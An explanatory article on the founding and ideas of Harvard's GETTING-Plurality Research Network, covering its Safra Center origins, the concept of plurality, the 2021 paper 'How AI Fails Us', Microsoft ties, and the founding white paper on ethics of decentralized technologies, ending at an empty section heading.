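# The GETTING-Plurality Research Network: its founding at Harvard's Safra Center and its later history

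## What is the GETTING-Plurality network, and what does its name mean?

The GETTING-Plurality Research Network is a group of scholars and technologists, centered on Harvard University, who study how democracies should govern new technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI) and how they could use those technologies to govern themselves better. The political philosopher Danielle Allen leads it. Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launched the network in spring 2023 and was its first host. The network now belongs to the Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, Allen's group at the Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation in the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of public policy.

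### The first host, the leader and the form

The Safra Center dates from 1986, when Harvard's president, Derek Bok, persuaded the political philosopher Dennis Thompson to come to Harvard and train people to teach courses on the moral problems students would meet in their careers. Bok had argued ten years earlier, in an article called "Can Ethics Be Taught?", that universities needed such courses. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *About Us*, Harvard then had few faculty working on ethics across disciplines, and within two years the program had won recognition as the university's first major interfaculty initiative, one drawing on several of Harvard's schools.

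The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics was originally called the Program in Ethics and the Professions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *At Harvard's Safra Center, a student intern learns about ethics* (2017), though the prepositions vary on the center's own pages. It took the Safra name in 2004, after a major gift from the Edmond J. Safra Philanthropic Foundation, according to the center's *Center for Ethics Timeline*.

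Allen was the center's third director, from 2015 to 2023. Thompson had focused on professional ethics, and the second director, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, on corruption in institutions. Under Allen the center also ran projects meant to change policy or schooling directly, including a civics curriculum for Massachusetts public schools and a four-month effort in 2020 on COVID-19 testing and contact tracing. The COVID work grew into the Justice, Health & Democracy Impact Initiative (JHD), a policy program run with outside partners. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *2022-2023 Annual Report*, which covers Allen's last year, lists 79 fellows and either 90 or 120 faculty affiliates, as Allen's letter and the statistics page give different figures.

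Allen is a classicist and political theorist. Harvard made her a University Professor, its highest faculty honor, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Danielle Allen named University Professor* (2016). Outside academia, she has been a newspaper columnist, chair of the Mellon Foundation and a candidate for governor of Massachusetts.

A research network links people who mostly hold jobs elsewhere. It is looser than a department, which appoints professors and teaches students for degrees, or a laboratory, which usually has its own staff working under one head. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation lists three leaders and 28 members on its current page, and most of the members have their main post outside Harvard. For example, Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, Cris Moore is at the Santa Fe Institute, and Nick Pyati works on strategy at Microsoft.

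The network's members meet in a research workshop. The Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality*, a notice for one session, describes the routine as a 75-minute Zoom meeting about one work that everyone is supposed to have read beforehand. A short presentation is followed by a commentator's response and general discussion. The network's output is therefore hard to count, because an author's membership alone doesn't show how much, if at all, these discussions shaped an article.

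### The two halves of the acronym

The network's full name is "Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality". If the N and the final G in "GETTING" both come from "Next-Generation", the second "Governance" has no letter in the acronym.

The phrase combines two jobs. "Governance of emerging technology" means deciding what rules should bind the people who build and sell new tools. One example is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the American law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Allison Stanger, a co-director of the network from 2024 to 2026, argued with Jaron Lanier and Audrey Tang that Congress should let Section 230 lapse and replace it with a version that protects human speech but not the algorithms that make posts go viral.

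"Technology innovations for next-generation governance" means using technology to govern. A fair example is the Allen Lab's survey of how cities and towns in Massachusetts use technology to involve residents, make decisions and deliver services. This is technology a town hall might buy, whereas in the Section 230 case the technology is what is being regulated.

The two jobs can conflict, since a government that relies on a company's software to consult its citizens has a reason to be lenient with that company. The founders still put both into one program, and "through Plurality" names the idea that was supposed to unite the two.

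### What "plurality" means

Audrey Tang, a civic hacker who became Taiwan's first digital minister, began using the word "plurality" for a technological agenda in 2016. Glen Weyl, an economist and senior adviser to the network, also adopted the word. He founded a research group at Microsoft called the Plural Technology Collaboratory. In *Plurality*, a book they wrote with an online community of contributors, Weyl and Tang look for a middle course between techno-libertarianism and centralized control of AI.

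Their short definition, in the *Plurality* chapter *What is ⿻?*, is "technology for collaboration across social difference". (The symbol is a Unicode character made of overlapping squares.) The longer definition has three parts, each associated with a thinker.

- The descriptive part comes from Hannah Arendt. Society is neither a heap of separate individuals nor one undivided whole. It is a mesh of overlapping groups, and people get their identities from where those groups cross.
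- The normative part comes from Allen. Diversity is like fuel, which can explode into conflict or drive progress, and societies succeed largely to the extent that they manage the second. Weyl and Tang cite Allen's 2017 essay on the "connected society", in which people form ties across lines of difference at a high rate.
- The prescriptive part is Tang's. Digital technology should be the engine that burns this fuel safely. Tang's title as minister contained a pun to the same effect, because the Mandarin word *shuwei* means both "digital" and "plural".

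So Allen supplied part of the idea before leading a network named after it. A year before the launch, Weyl (2022) credited Allen and Tang, who both sat with Weyl on the board of the RadicalxChange Foundation, with much of what *Why I Am a Pluralist* contains. The essay is also a better guide than the book to what "plurality" meant when the founders chose the word, since the book was still in progress at the launch.

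The essay lists five principles for plural institutions: recognize groups as more than the sum of their members, leave each group in charge of its own affairs, keep the rules between groups neutral, give extra weight to agreement that crosses group lines, and let the set of recognized groups change over time. The fourth is the most distinctive, and it departs from ordinary majority voting. Suppose a town of 100 people has two factions of equal size, and two proposals each win 50 votes. The first gets all its votes from one faction, while the second gets 25 from each. The proposals tie in a simple count, but on Weyl's principle the second deserves more credence, because people who usually disagree have agreed on it.

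Weyl anticipates the objection that nobody opposes cooperation among diverse groups, and answers it with examples that many people do oppose. The United States Senate gives every state two seats, whatever its population. Lebanon allots public offices by religion. Corporatism, which gives industries and occupations political representation, had its most ambitious trial under fascist governments. These cases make the idea concrete, but they also show its main danger: official recognition can keep a group from changing or give its leaders control over it. Weyl therefore adds that groups must answer to their members and be free to form and dissolve, and suggests that algorithms from the study of social networks could handle the resulting complexity. That last suggestion is a research proposal, and the case for plurality as a *technology* depends on it a good deal.

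### The case against a single machine intelligence

Weyl's essay names two dominant directions in technology that are in tension with pluralism: AI, and the cluster around Web3 and the metaverse. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), published two months earlier, gives the fuller argument about AI. Allen and Weyl wrote it with Divya Siddarth, who worked with Weyl at Microsoft and RadicalxChange; Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT; Michael Jordan, who is at Berkeley; Kate Crawford, who was at the University of Southern California; and James Evans, who was at the University of Chicago.

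The paper by Siddarth and colleagues is dated December 1, 2021. JHD and the Kennedy School's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy published it as a discussion paper, in an edition also dated December 2021. A Kennedy School listing gives April 14, 2022, but the date on the paper itself is safer to use.

The paper criticizes "actually existing AI", a term modeled on "actually existing socialism". It means AI as the leading companies of the time (OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory) funded and described it. The paper identifies three commitments in this approach and objects to each.

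**Competition with humans.** If engineers measure progress by whether a machine matches people at a task, they will build substitutes for people. Siddarth and colleagues draw on Acemoglu's work with Pascual Restrepo, which separates two effects of technology on labor: machines take over existing tasks, and they create new tasks at which people are better. Between 1947 and 1987 the two effects roughly balanced, and workers' share of income held steady. After that, displacement outpaced the creation of new tasks. In a footnote, Siddarth and colleagues add that machines far below or far above human level displace few workers, which makes parity with humans the most harmful goal. They praise AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does something people were never good at and gives medical researchers something they need.

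It is less clear how much of this is evidence against AI in particular. The paper cites an estimate that automation explains 50 to 70 percent of the rise in wage inequality in the period, but concedes that this automation did not rely on the tools now called AI. It blames an earlier generation of robotics, developed with the same ambitions.

The paper argues that the pursuit of **autonomy** in AI rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. It attributes the ability to solve useful problems mostly to groups and cultures. Anatomically modern humans improved their stone tools very slowly until they had institutions for communicating and for remembering things together. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to go wrong once a system optimizes for it. A machine that pursues a fixed goal on its own has more opportunities to go wrong in this way than one that has to keep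 consulting people. Its designers can't avoid the problem by writing the goal down completely, because even a student's preferences over one semester's possible course schedules, stated with full flexibility, would take more storage than all the world's computers have.

**Centralization** is meant to follow from the other two. If success means what the machine can do by itself, the ideal project spends as much as possible on the machine and employs as few people as possible. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in a single year, directed by about 150 employees, and the authors calculate that the Soviet planning agency Gosplan had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975. Central planners failed because they could not gather and use what people on the ground knew, and the authors expect AI's planners to fail for the same reason.

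The comparison between OpenAI and Gosplan is vivid but inexact, because Gosplan allocated investment for a whole economy and OpenAI had rivals. The paper's better evidence for concentration is that a few companies can set the terms on which everyone else gets information, credit or work.

The paper also responds to the objection that capitalism is really to blame. It agrees that incentives are part of the problem, but argues that clicks and "engagement" are poor proxies even for long-run profit. Companies chase them because they are easy to measure, a habit the paper traces to the way AI research frames problems.

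They want to replace the three commitments with complementarity (machines that add to what people can do), participation (people helping to set the goals) and mutualism (many decentralized projects building on one another). Their leading example is Taiwan, where the vTaiwan and Join platforms let citizens deliberate on policy online. According to the paper, more than half of the country's 24 million people had taken part. But they admit that they have no overall measure of how much good such projects do, so the comparison is uneven because it sets documented harms against promising cases.

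The 2021 paper argues that general, autonomous machine intelligence is an implausible goal and that pursuing it concentrates power. The rapid progress of large models since then counts against the first claim and, if anything, adds to the worry behind the second. Weyl's view had already shifted somewhat by the spring of 2023, when he, Jain and colleagues wrote in *Introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory* that systems such as GPT-4 might become a general-purpose technology comparable to electricity. This was not a reversal, because the 2021 paper had located the danger in the vision of general, autonomous intelligence, not in the models.

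### Three versions of the wording

The network's launch text contains the same view of intelligence as *How AI Fails Us*, though it does not cite that paper. In *Announcing New Research Network on the Governance of Emerging Technologies through Plurality*, the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics bases the network's approach on "the plural (and not singular) nature of human and (possibly) artificial intelligence". The Harvard Gazette's *Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics launches research network* uses the same words. Later descriptions differ, including the one in *GETTING-Plurality Research Network*, a page from Lazar's research group, MINT Lab.

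| Page | What the name stands for | Whose intelligence is plural |
|---|---|---|
| Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, 2023 | Governance of Emerging Technology and Technology Innovations for Next-Generation Governance through Plurality | "human and (possibly) artificial" |
| MINT Lab, undated | Not spelled out | "human and artificial" |
| Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, current | Governance of Emerging Technology and Tech Innovations for Next-Gen Governance | "human" |

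The MINT Lab page must date from after the launch, since it places the network at the Allen Lab, but it is unknown whether it came before or after the Allen Lab's own text. Of the three versions, the first leaves open whether artificial intelligence is plural, the second states that it is, and the third doesn't address this. Only the first includes "(and not singular)", the wording closest to the 2021 paper.

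None of these pages gives a reason for the changes, which could reflect a shift of view or just an editor's wish for a shorter sentence. The network is still called GETTING-Plurality, but the current expansion of its name no longer includes the word "plurality".

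## When and how did the Safra Center set up the network?

The Safra Center launched the network publicly in March 2023, most likely on March 19. Preparation began earlier, with Allen and Weyl's work together at the center since 2020 and the center's project with Microsoft on the ethics of "decentralized social technologies". The founders used that term for blockchains, federated social media and other tools meant to spread digital power more widely. No known document from 2022 mentions the network by name.

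### The launch date

The best evidence for the exact launch date is a Microsoft post introducing the Plural Technology Collaboratory, in which Weyl and colleagues wrote that the Safra Center was "today launching an allied GETTING-Plurality initiative". Microsoft's web record dates the post to 6:40 a.m. Pacific time on March 19, 2023. The text mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released on March 14, so it can't have been written much earlier than that.

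The exact day is uncertain. March 19 was a Sunday, an unusual day for a university and a company to make an announcement. Microsoft changed the post on March 22, and an editor can set a post's date by hand. The center's launch statement, which the Harvard Gazette reprinted, has no date in its text.

The dates in the web addresses of the network's posts are consistent with a launch that weekend or soon after. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *New GETTING-Plurality Research Network Brief* (2023), a notice of April 17, links to three of these posts. The founding white paper has March 18 in its address, a page for Kinney Zalesne, one of the brief's two authors, has March 20, and the post about the brief has April 17. The launch can't have come later than April 17, because the notice already presents the brief as the network's work. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation's *News of the Edmond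 & Lily Safra Center for Ethics* also reports the launch, but without a date. It describes a March 23 lecture as past and an April 26 symposium as upcoming, so it must have been written between the two.

People sometimes date the network to 2022, which is right only if they mean the academic year 2022–23 or the preparatory work. The Edmond J. Safra Foundation's account from July 2022, *Edmond and Lily Safra Center for Ethics, Harvard University*, includes AI among the center's fields but does not mention the network. Because the account is short, the omission proves little by itself.

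Two web pages could mislead someone looking for an earlier founding date. Microsoft Research's *Plural Technology Collaboratory*, the home page of Weyl's group, is dated October 20, 2022, and displays the network's logo. But Microsoft has edited the page since, as recently as November 2025, and the logo's address shows that the file was uploaded in March 2023. The Plurality Institute's *Cooperate Across Difference* describes a "Plurality Research Network" with both Allen and Weyl on its team, but this is a separate network run by the institute, which Weyl chairs. The page still uses the original name of Weyl's Microsoft group, so it probably predates the Harvard launch.

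### Preparation from 2020 onward

During the pandemic, Weyl was co-chair and technical lead of the Safra Center's Rapid Response Task Force on COVID-19, according to biographies from the Ash Center and Microsoft Research. Allen was then the center's director. The center wanted a response to the virus that would serve health, the economy, justice and democracy together. The results included three policy roadmaps, 23 white papers, technical manuals and data tools, according to the Edmond J. Safra Foundation. One subject was contact tracing, which raises the same sort of question as the network's later work: how a democracy can use a powerful technology and still keep control of it.

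Allen, Weyl and Siddarth had already written about technology more than a year before the launch. They co-wrote *How AI Fails Us*, which JHD, the program that came out of the pandemic work, co-published in 2021.

Others at the center were also working on technology and democracy. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics's annual report for 2022–23 features two new books on the subject. Joshua Simons, a former fellow, wrote *Algorithms for the People*, on how to make democracy central to AI governance. Mathias Risse, co-director of the graduate fellowships, wrote *Political Theory of the Digital Age*. The center also housed Embedded EthiCS, a program that places ethics modules in computer science courses. Universities elsewhere in the United States have copied it.

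Microsoft was involved in the preparation by October 2022, the date of the web page. The research group was first called the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory. In *Introducing the Decentralized Social Technology Collaboratory*, Siddarth and Weyl named four outside collaborators: the Safra Center, a center at Berkeley, the accounting firm EY, and Protocol Labs, a company that develops decentralized data storage. They wrote that speculation and fraud in Web3 had discouraged many legitimate institutions from developing decentralized technologies at all.

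The group had five lines of work: environmental sustainability, digital identity, privacy-preserving data structures, the governance of large AI models, and ethics. The Safra Center's part was in ethics. Researchers from both institutions were to develop an ethics for decentralized social technologies, drawing on AI ethics and bioethics.

*Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies* (Allen, Frankel and colleagues, 2023), the network's founding white paper, took exactly this route, so it was almost certainly the joint project. Weyl and Siddarth wrote it with Allen, Simons and two of the center's undergraduate fellows, Eli Frankel and Woojin Lim. They discuss the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, so they were still writing late that year.

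JHD published the paper in March 2023. Price (2023) reviewed it on March 28 in *Building an ethical framework for decentralized social technologies*, written for a trade association of digital publishers. Price credited the paper to JHD and did not mention the network, although it had probably launched nine days earlier. By April 17 the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics was calling the paper the network's "foundational white paper". The founders seem to have had a project, a publisher and most of their collaborators before they had a network, or at least before they used its name in public.

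### The launch with Microsoft

On March 19, Microsoft relaunched an existing group under a new name. Weyl and colleagues attributed the change to the rise of generative foundation models, large AI models such as GPT-4 that produce text or other content and that developers can adapt to many tasks. They expected these models to make deception easier and more convincing, and wanted to study the social and technical changes needed in response. The program still included blockchains and similar tools, but largely as part of that response. Cryptography, for example, could help people verify who or what had produced a piece of content.

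The group's lines of work also changed, to verifiability and provenance, economy, society, politics and governance, and the organization of production. Ethics no longer had its own heading. Weyl and colleagues do not explain the change, but perhaps the Harvard network had taken over that work. The new program lists Allen under "society" for developing a consortium on "next-generation badging", a more flexible way to assess and record what students have learned.

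The word "allied" and the evidence for a joint launch both come from Microsoft. The launch statement from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics lists Microsoft Research only as one of nine "impact partners", organizations that would help turn the network's research into practice, and does not mention the Collaboratory. The two institutions evidently coordinated their timing, but neither announcement gives Microsoft a formal say in how the network was run.

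The Safra Center named Allen as leader and four other people: Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College; Shlomit Wagman, a lawyer who had headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority; Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on computer security; and Weyl. It described them as among the network's "senior advisors, fellows, and researchers", without saying who held which role. Weyl was, or soon became, a senior advisor, but has also claimed to be the network's founder. Wagman had been involved before the launch, since Allen and colleagues thank her for comments on drafts of the white paper.

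Some of the partners were already close to the founders:

- Weyl founded the Plurality Institute and the RadicalxChange Foundation, and worked at Microsoft Research.
- Siddarth belonged to the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on ways for the public to steer new technology.
- Ethan Zuckerman, another of the white paper's early readers, led the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure at the University of Massachusetts.

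The remaining four were New_ Public, a nonprofit that designs online public spaces; the Council for Responsible Social Media; the Open Society University Network; and the Digital Humanism Initiative. So more than half of the partners had a link to someone who had written or commented on the white paper. New academic networks usually start from the people their founders know, but these links make the list weaker evidence of outside interest than its length suggests. The Safra Center did not specify what any partner had agreed to do.

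### The network's place in the center

The network was part of JHD, the policy program that the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics ran with Brown University's School of Public Health and the think tank New America. The center's annual report lists the network under "Responsible Technology", one of JHD's four lines of work.

JHD grew out of the center's view that officials making government policy too often put efficiency ahead of ethics and lose touch with the communities they are supposed to serve. Its approach was "co-design", in which scholars would work with local leaders and practitioners while a policy was still taking shape, instead of handing over finished advice. The problems that came up would then inform the scholars' research.

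JHD's work on emergency response is the clearest example of this method. Some American cities have begun sending health or community workers, instead of police, to people in crisis. JHD brought places with such programs into a "community of practice", a group that meets to compare experiences and whose guiding aims are racial equity in health and public participation. Some of these places also joined a research study.

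In its work on economic security, JHD was compiling a catalog of the well-being measures that governments use as alternatives to gross domestic product. It also led a team in a Census Bureau program that brings together technologists, federal agencies and communities to build digital tools. Its genetics researchers developed a definition of genetic ancestry that separates it from race, published it in *Science*, and followed it with guidance for other researchers.

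The network fitted this method loosely, at least at the start. The center describes its members as philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists, legal scholars and technologists. The list includes no public officials, and none of the nine launch partners was a government body. Unlike JHD's emergency-response project, which had cities to work with from early on, the network started with a paper and a group of experts.

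It also differed from the center's two other main activities. The fellowships mostly paid for individuals to pursue their own research. Robert Hughes, for instance, spent the year on questions such as whether a low-wage job benefits or harms the person who takes it, and presented the work to other fellows for criticism. The Design Studio for Civics & Ethics Pedagogy developed courses and teaching materials, from school civics to professional training. Embedded EthiCS was part of the Design Studio, so the center taught the ethics of technology in one program and did policy research on it in another. The activities overlapped, however, as three of the white paper's six authors were current or former fellows.

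### Funding and the overlap with Microsoft

No published figure for the network's budget has been found. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics reported "nearly $1 million" in new funding for 2022–23 in its annual report, but this was for all of JHD. The Design Studio raised nearly $5 million in the same year. The network may have received none of the JHD money or a large part of it.

The report says that foundation grants supported JHD's individual projects and that it will name them. It lists the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation as a source of "substantial funding" for the emergency-response work, but lists no funder for responsible technology. The report may have left out a grant, or the network may not have had one of its own that year. A network whose members mostly draw salaries elsewhere can start on very little money.

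Neither the launch statement nor the Microsoft post mentions any payment from Microsoft. Several people have well-documented ties to both Microsoft and the network. Weyl led a Microsoft research group while advising the network, and his Microsoft Research biography lists both positions. Two of the white paper's six authors gave Microsoft Research as an affiliation. Nick Pyati, now at Microsoft, wrote the April research brief with Zalesne.

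The Microsoft affiliations matter because the network proposed to study how governments should regulate AI. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so it had an interest in which rules academics recommended. The founders disclosed the affiliations on the white paper's title page. Allen and colleagues also state there that the views are their own and that neither Harvard nor JHD endorses them, though the disclaimer does not mention Microsoft.

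*How AI Fails Us*, which Weyl and Siddarth co-wrote, is some evidence that working for Microsoft did not stop them from criticizing its choices. The paper used the company's investment in OpenAI as its example of Soviet-style central planning. But one critical paper is not a safeguard against conflicts of interest, and neither institution's announcement explains how the network would handle one. No published criticism of the network's independence has turned up.

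## What did the founders want the network to do?

The founders wanted the network to work on both aims in its name, governing new technologies and using them to govern, while the technologies were still taking shape. The launch statement describes a broad program with few specifics. Most of the reasoning is in the white paper, *Ethics of Decentralized Social Technologies*, which is largely about blockchain. It argues that people should experiment with such technologies under supervision and judge the results by whether they help people flourish.

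### The program at the launch

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics announced three kinds of work for the network: foundational theory, policy development, and "field-building", which usually means drawing enough researchers to a subject for it to become its own field. The center promised conceptual papers, practical guidance for policymakers, workshops with the people a technology affects, and "creative pedagogy", a term it did not explain. It set no deadlines or quantities, so it is hard to judge whether the network met these goals.

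The statement names four areas of focus:

- the ethics and governance of generative foundation models;
- "digitally-empowered equitable ownership and governance", or ways for people to own and run things together with digital tools;
- strategies that American agencies, multinational bodies and regulators around the world could follow, both for governing technology and for innovating with it;
- "next-generation deliberation", or new methods for large groups to discuss and decide.

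The first is about how to govern technology, while ownership and deliberation are about using technology to govern. The work for regulators covers both. The center justified the whole program by claiming that AI and decentralized social technologies had brought society to a "constitutional moment", a phrase from the white paper.

### What makes a moment constitutional

The legal theorist Bruce Ackerman popularized the term "constitutional moment" for the points in American history when lawmaking took on constitutional significance. Allen and colleagues use it more loosely. They argue that political institutions rest on a "social platform" of economic, demographic and technological facts, and that people have to redesign the institutions when these facts change. For example, the global bodies set up after the two world wars would have been impossible without air travel.

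They define a constitutional moment as one that transforms at least one of five things: political institutions, the structure of civil society, the organization of the economy, the way people commonly understand any of these, and the apparatus of the state along with the social relationships inside it. The written constitution need not change. Because transforming one is enough, the definition is easy to meet, and the argument depends mostly on the examples.

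The white paper's best example is social media. The American founders expected distance to moderate politics. People with extreme views lived far apart and could reach the public sphere only through elected representatives, who would combine and moderate the views they heard. Social media lets such people find each other and act together from anywhere, so representatives lose much of their moderating role and some new institution has to take it over. This is plausible, but the white paper offers no evidence of how much of today's extremism it explains. The telegraph, radio and cheap travel had also been making distance less of a barrier for more than a century already.

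The case for blockchain is more of a forecast. Allen and colleagues list ten old "social technologies" that they expect blockchain to change, including property titles, notaries, identity documents, money transfers, voting and courts. For instance, a public office now records who owns a house, and a blockchain could keep that record without the office. Most of the list similarly describes what blockchains could do. One of the few claims about the present is that blockchains process more transactions than credit cards. Card networks handle far more payments, so this could be true only of the value transferred, if at all.

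Allen and colleagues then describe two futures. In the bad one, private companies take over identity, payments and eventually policing, and whoever holds the most digital coins has the most votes. In the good one, new publics form to govern the side effects of technology democratically, as the philosopher John Dewey hoped in 1927. They decline to say which is likelier, because they think it depends on choices that people have yet to make.

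### The ethics of experimentalism

To guide those choices, the white paper borrows from two older fields. One is AI ethics, where researchers spent years on questions such as how a biased dataset produces a biased prediction and, according to the white paper, took almost a decade to recognize the importance of democratic control. Allen and colleagues want the ethics of decentralized technologies to recognize it from the start. The field would focus more on overseeing a continuing series of experiments than on ruling on each use of a blockchain.

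Allen and colleagues also explain why the standard ethical theories don't help much in a constitutional moment. Economists who weigh costs against benefits need to estimate the consequences of an action, and philosophers who apply moral rules need to know in advance which rules fit. But in a constitutional moment, decisions create possibilities nobody could have listed beforehand. They admit that both theories might work without such static assumptions, so they object to the way people usually apply them.

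Their alternative, an "ethics of experimentalism", relies on a 2022 essay by the economist Dani Rodrik and the political scientist Charles Sabel. When nobody can foresee the risks, the parties agree on broad goals and interim targets instead of a complete contract. They meet regularly to review progress, settle disagreements and decide whether to continue. Rodrik and Sabel find this kind of regulation in food safety, civil aviation and pharmaceuticals.

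The name of the method, "prudent vigilance", comes from bioethics. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a self-replicating bacterial cell with a wholly synthetic genome, and President Obama gave a bioethics commission six months to report on synthetic biology. The commission looked for a middle way between the precautionary principle, which requires a technology's promoters to show that it is safe, and a "proactionary" principle, which requires its critics to show that it is harmful. Under the commission's definition, given in *The Ethics of Synthetic Biology* (Gutmann 2011), prudent vigilance requires assessing benefits and risks both before and after a project begins, continuing to assess them as the technology spreads, and having ways to limit its use when necessary.

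Allen and colleagues turn this into four requirements for technologists:

1. State the goals of the experiment and justify them.
2. Set up a governance structure to oversee its design and evaluation.
3. Report publicly what worked, what failed and what nobody intended.
4. Create clear mechanisms for democratic oversight, together with public authorities.

Governments have to stay informed and bring new practices under existing oversight. In the white paper's example of failure, governments did not treat a platform's algorithmic selection of posts as a form of editing and publishing.

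The authors think there is a *duty* to experiment with decentralized technologies because they hold such promise for problems of collective action, such as climate change. This is a weak point, because the authors also describe many of the technologies' promises as hypothetical. A hypothetical benefit may justify a small trial, but it is harder to see how it could oblige anyone to run one.

### Human flourishing as the standard

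The white paper proposes human flourishing as the standard for regular reviews. It does not prescribe one good life, but it holds that people who flourish direct their own lives. To do this, they need protection from interference and a share in governing their society, which makes democracy part of flourishing. Allen calls the resulting theory "power-sharing liberalism". The white paper pairs five of the theory's values with features that blockchain developers already prize, and acknowledges that the pairs fit loosely.

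| Democratic value | Blockchain counterpart | Where they come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Non-domination: nobody is subject to another's arbitrary power | Trustlessness: the system works without anyone's good faith | Fraud can still surround a trustless blockchain, and people need some institutions they can trust |
| Self-determination of individuals and communities | User control of data and identity | People short of money may have to sell their privacy |
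| Egalitarian pluralism | Decentralization | A decentralized network can exist inside a society where power is concentrated |
| Capacity to coordinate across groups | Coordination without middlemen | The powerful can coordinate against everyone else |
| Collective ownership | Shared digital ownership | The wealthy can share ownership among themselves |

*Putting Flourishing First* (Zalesne and Pyati, 2023), the network's brief on the white paper, reduces the argument to four steps: the purpose of technology is to advance human flourishing; flourishing requires autonomy; autonomy requires the values of democratic governance; and people can use those values to assess new technologies. The brief is admiring, but Zalesne and Pyati concede that the five pairs, which they call the "adapter kit", won't work precisely or predictably.

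The fourth step is the weakest, because a project could score well on decentralization and do nothing for equality. The first step is really a demand, since, as Zalesne and Pyati note, the companies that build most products answer to shareholders and generally make no commitment to flourishing. Their summary leaves out prudent vigilance, so someone who read only the brief would learn the standard but not the procedure.

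### A worked case: organizations run by blockchain rules

The white paper applies its method to "distributed autonomous organizations", or DAOs. Members of a DAO pool money or other assets in a shared digital wallet and vote, usually with tokens, on how to use them. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, are supposed to carry out the decisions automatically. Allen and colleagues discuss the opportunities and risks of DAOs and make recommendations, and their discussion also shows what their four requirements would involve.

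DAOs could support self-determination by giving people a place to try new voting methods, such as quadratic voting, in which each extra vote on the same issue costs the voter more than the last. They could also help scattered groups coordinate.

**Governance.** DAOs usually give members votes in proportion to their tokens. Suppose 100 members hold 1,000 tokens in total, and one of them, an investment fund, acquires 510. The fund can now outvote the other 99 members on everything. It could vote to transfer the group's assets to itself, because DAOs often lack the legal protections that stop a majority shareholder from looting a company. A DAO that claims to promote self-determination fails the review at this point. The white paper calls token voting "a recipe for runaway plutocracy" and recommends trying reputation scores and tokens that holders can't transfer. But these carry a risk too,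 because a bad reputation could follow a person permanently, as the paper warns elsewhere.

The authors recommend investing in audits of smart contracts. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of the first prominent DAO and took about $60 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The dispute over how to respond split Ethereum in two. The authors add that an audit can't be purely technical, because members also need to understand the rules that bind them.

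**Democratic oversight.** The white paper is less detailed on this subject. It proposes tying the ethical review of applications such as DAOs to investment, so that a project whose backers expect it to reach national or global scale would have to build in the principles of flourishing. American securities law may exempt a token if its network is "sufficiently decentralized", and the white paper argues that this test should cover social and economic power as well as technical design. It also proposes a public or civil governance body for the underlying blockchains, to settle conflicts when the effects fall unequally. It does not specify who would appoint this body or how bad the results would have to be before the body stopped an experiment.

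They also acknowledge that most existing DAOs depend heavily on human management and that some may not use smart contracts. The case is therefore mostly about organizations that people might build later.

### Does blockchain matter this much?

Allen and colleagues acknowledge the objection that crypto-assets are used for fraud. They cite figures from two American agencies showing that 40 percent of consumer complaints about crypto-assets over four years concerned fraud and scams, and that more than 46,000 people reported losing over $1 billion to crypto scams in 15 months. They answer that a technology open to abuse may still change society. This is true, but removing a reason for doubt doesn't show that blockchain will have large effects.

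The FTX exchange lacked proper records, accounting controls and clear lines of decision-making, which they similarly take as a sign of how urgently the field needs governance. However, FTX was a centralized company that held its customers' money, so its collapse supports ordinary financial regulation at least as well as it supports a new ethics of decentralized technology.

No published critique of the white paper itself has been found, but others had already attacked its premise. In June 2022, 26 technologists wrote to leaders of Congress that blockchain was badly suited, now or in the future, to nearly every public benefit its promoters claimed for it, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Letter Calls Crypto "risky, flawed, and unproven digital financial instruments"*. Bruce Schneier signed the letter, CoinDesk reported in *Tech Experts Lobby Washington Criticizing Crypto, Blockchain* (2022).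 Nine months later the Safra Center named him among the network's people, so the network evidently did not require agreement with its founding paper. Weyl also concedes, on an undated personal website, that decentralized technologies have so far failed to reproduce many critical features of existing institutions. Opinion in the field remains divided, and *Ethics of Blockchain Technologies* (2025) still presents systems that anyone can join without permission as technically and socially significant.

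There is better evidence on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers that exchange posts. Xavier (2024), in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises*, counted active users on 21,146 servers and found that half of the users were on 20 of them. Users of Mastodon, the most common software, can move their followers to another server but not their old posts, which gives them a reason to stay. Email and the web also began as open systems and became concentrated. Xavier's data suggest that the Fediverse is still less concentrated than social media in general. These findings support the white paper's warning that decentralized technology does not guarantee decentralized power, but they also make a constitutional transformation look less likely.

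Prudent vigilance had critics from the start. In Friends of the Earth's *Groups criticize Presidential Commissions recommendations on synthetic biology* (2010), 57 organizations objected that the commission had ignored the precautionary principle. Gregory Kaebnick, a bioethics scholar, wrote in The Hastings Center's *Carefully Precautionary about Synthetic Biology?* (2012) that the phrase "sounds meaty but does not substantively slow the field". Gutmann, who chaired the commission, had replied to earlier critics that it wanted coordinated monitoring by federal agencies and open public debate. But the commission recommended no new regulations and no moratorium.

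Kaebnick's point also applies to the white paper. Allen and colleagues go beyond the commission by proposing a new governance body, but they say it should not aim to block transformative infrastructure. They also say that technologists should abandon an experiment when it proves them wrong. Without a threshold or an authority to enforce it, whether technologists do so depends on the goodwill of people who may have money at stake.

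### From blockchain to AI

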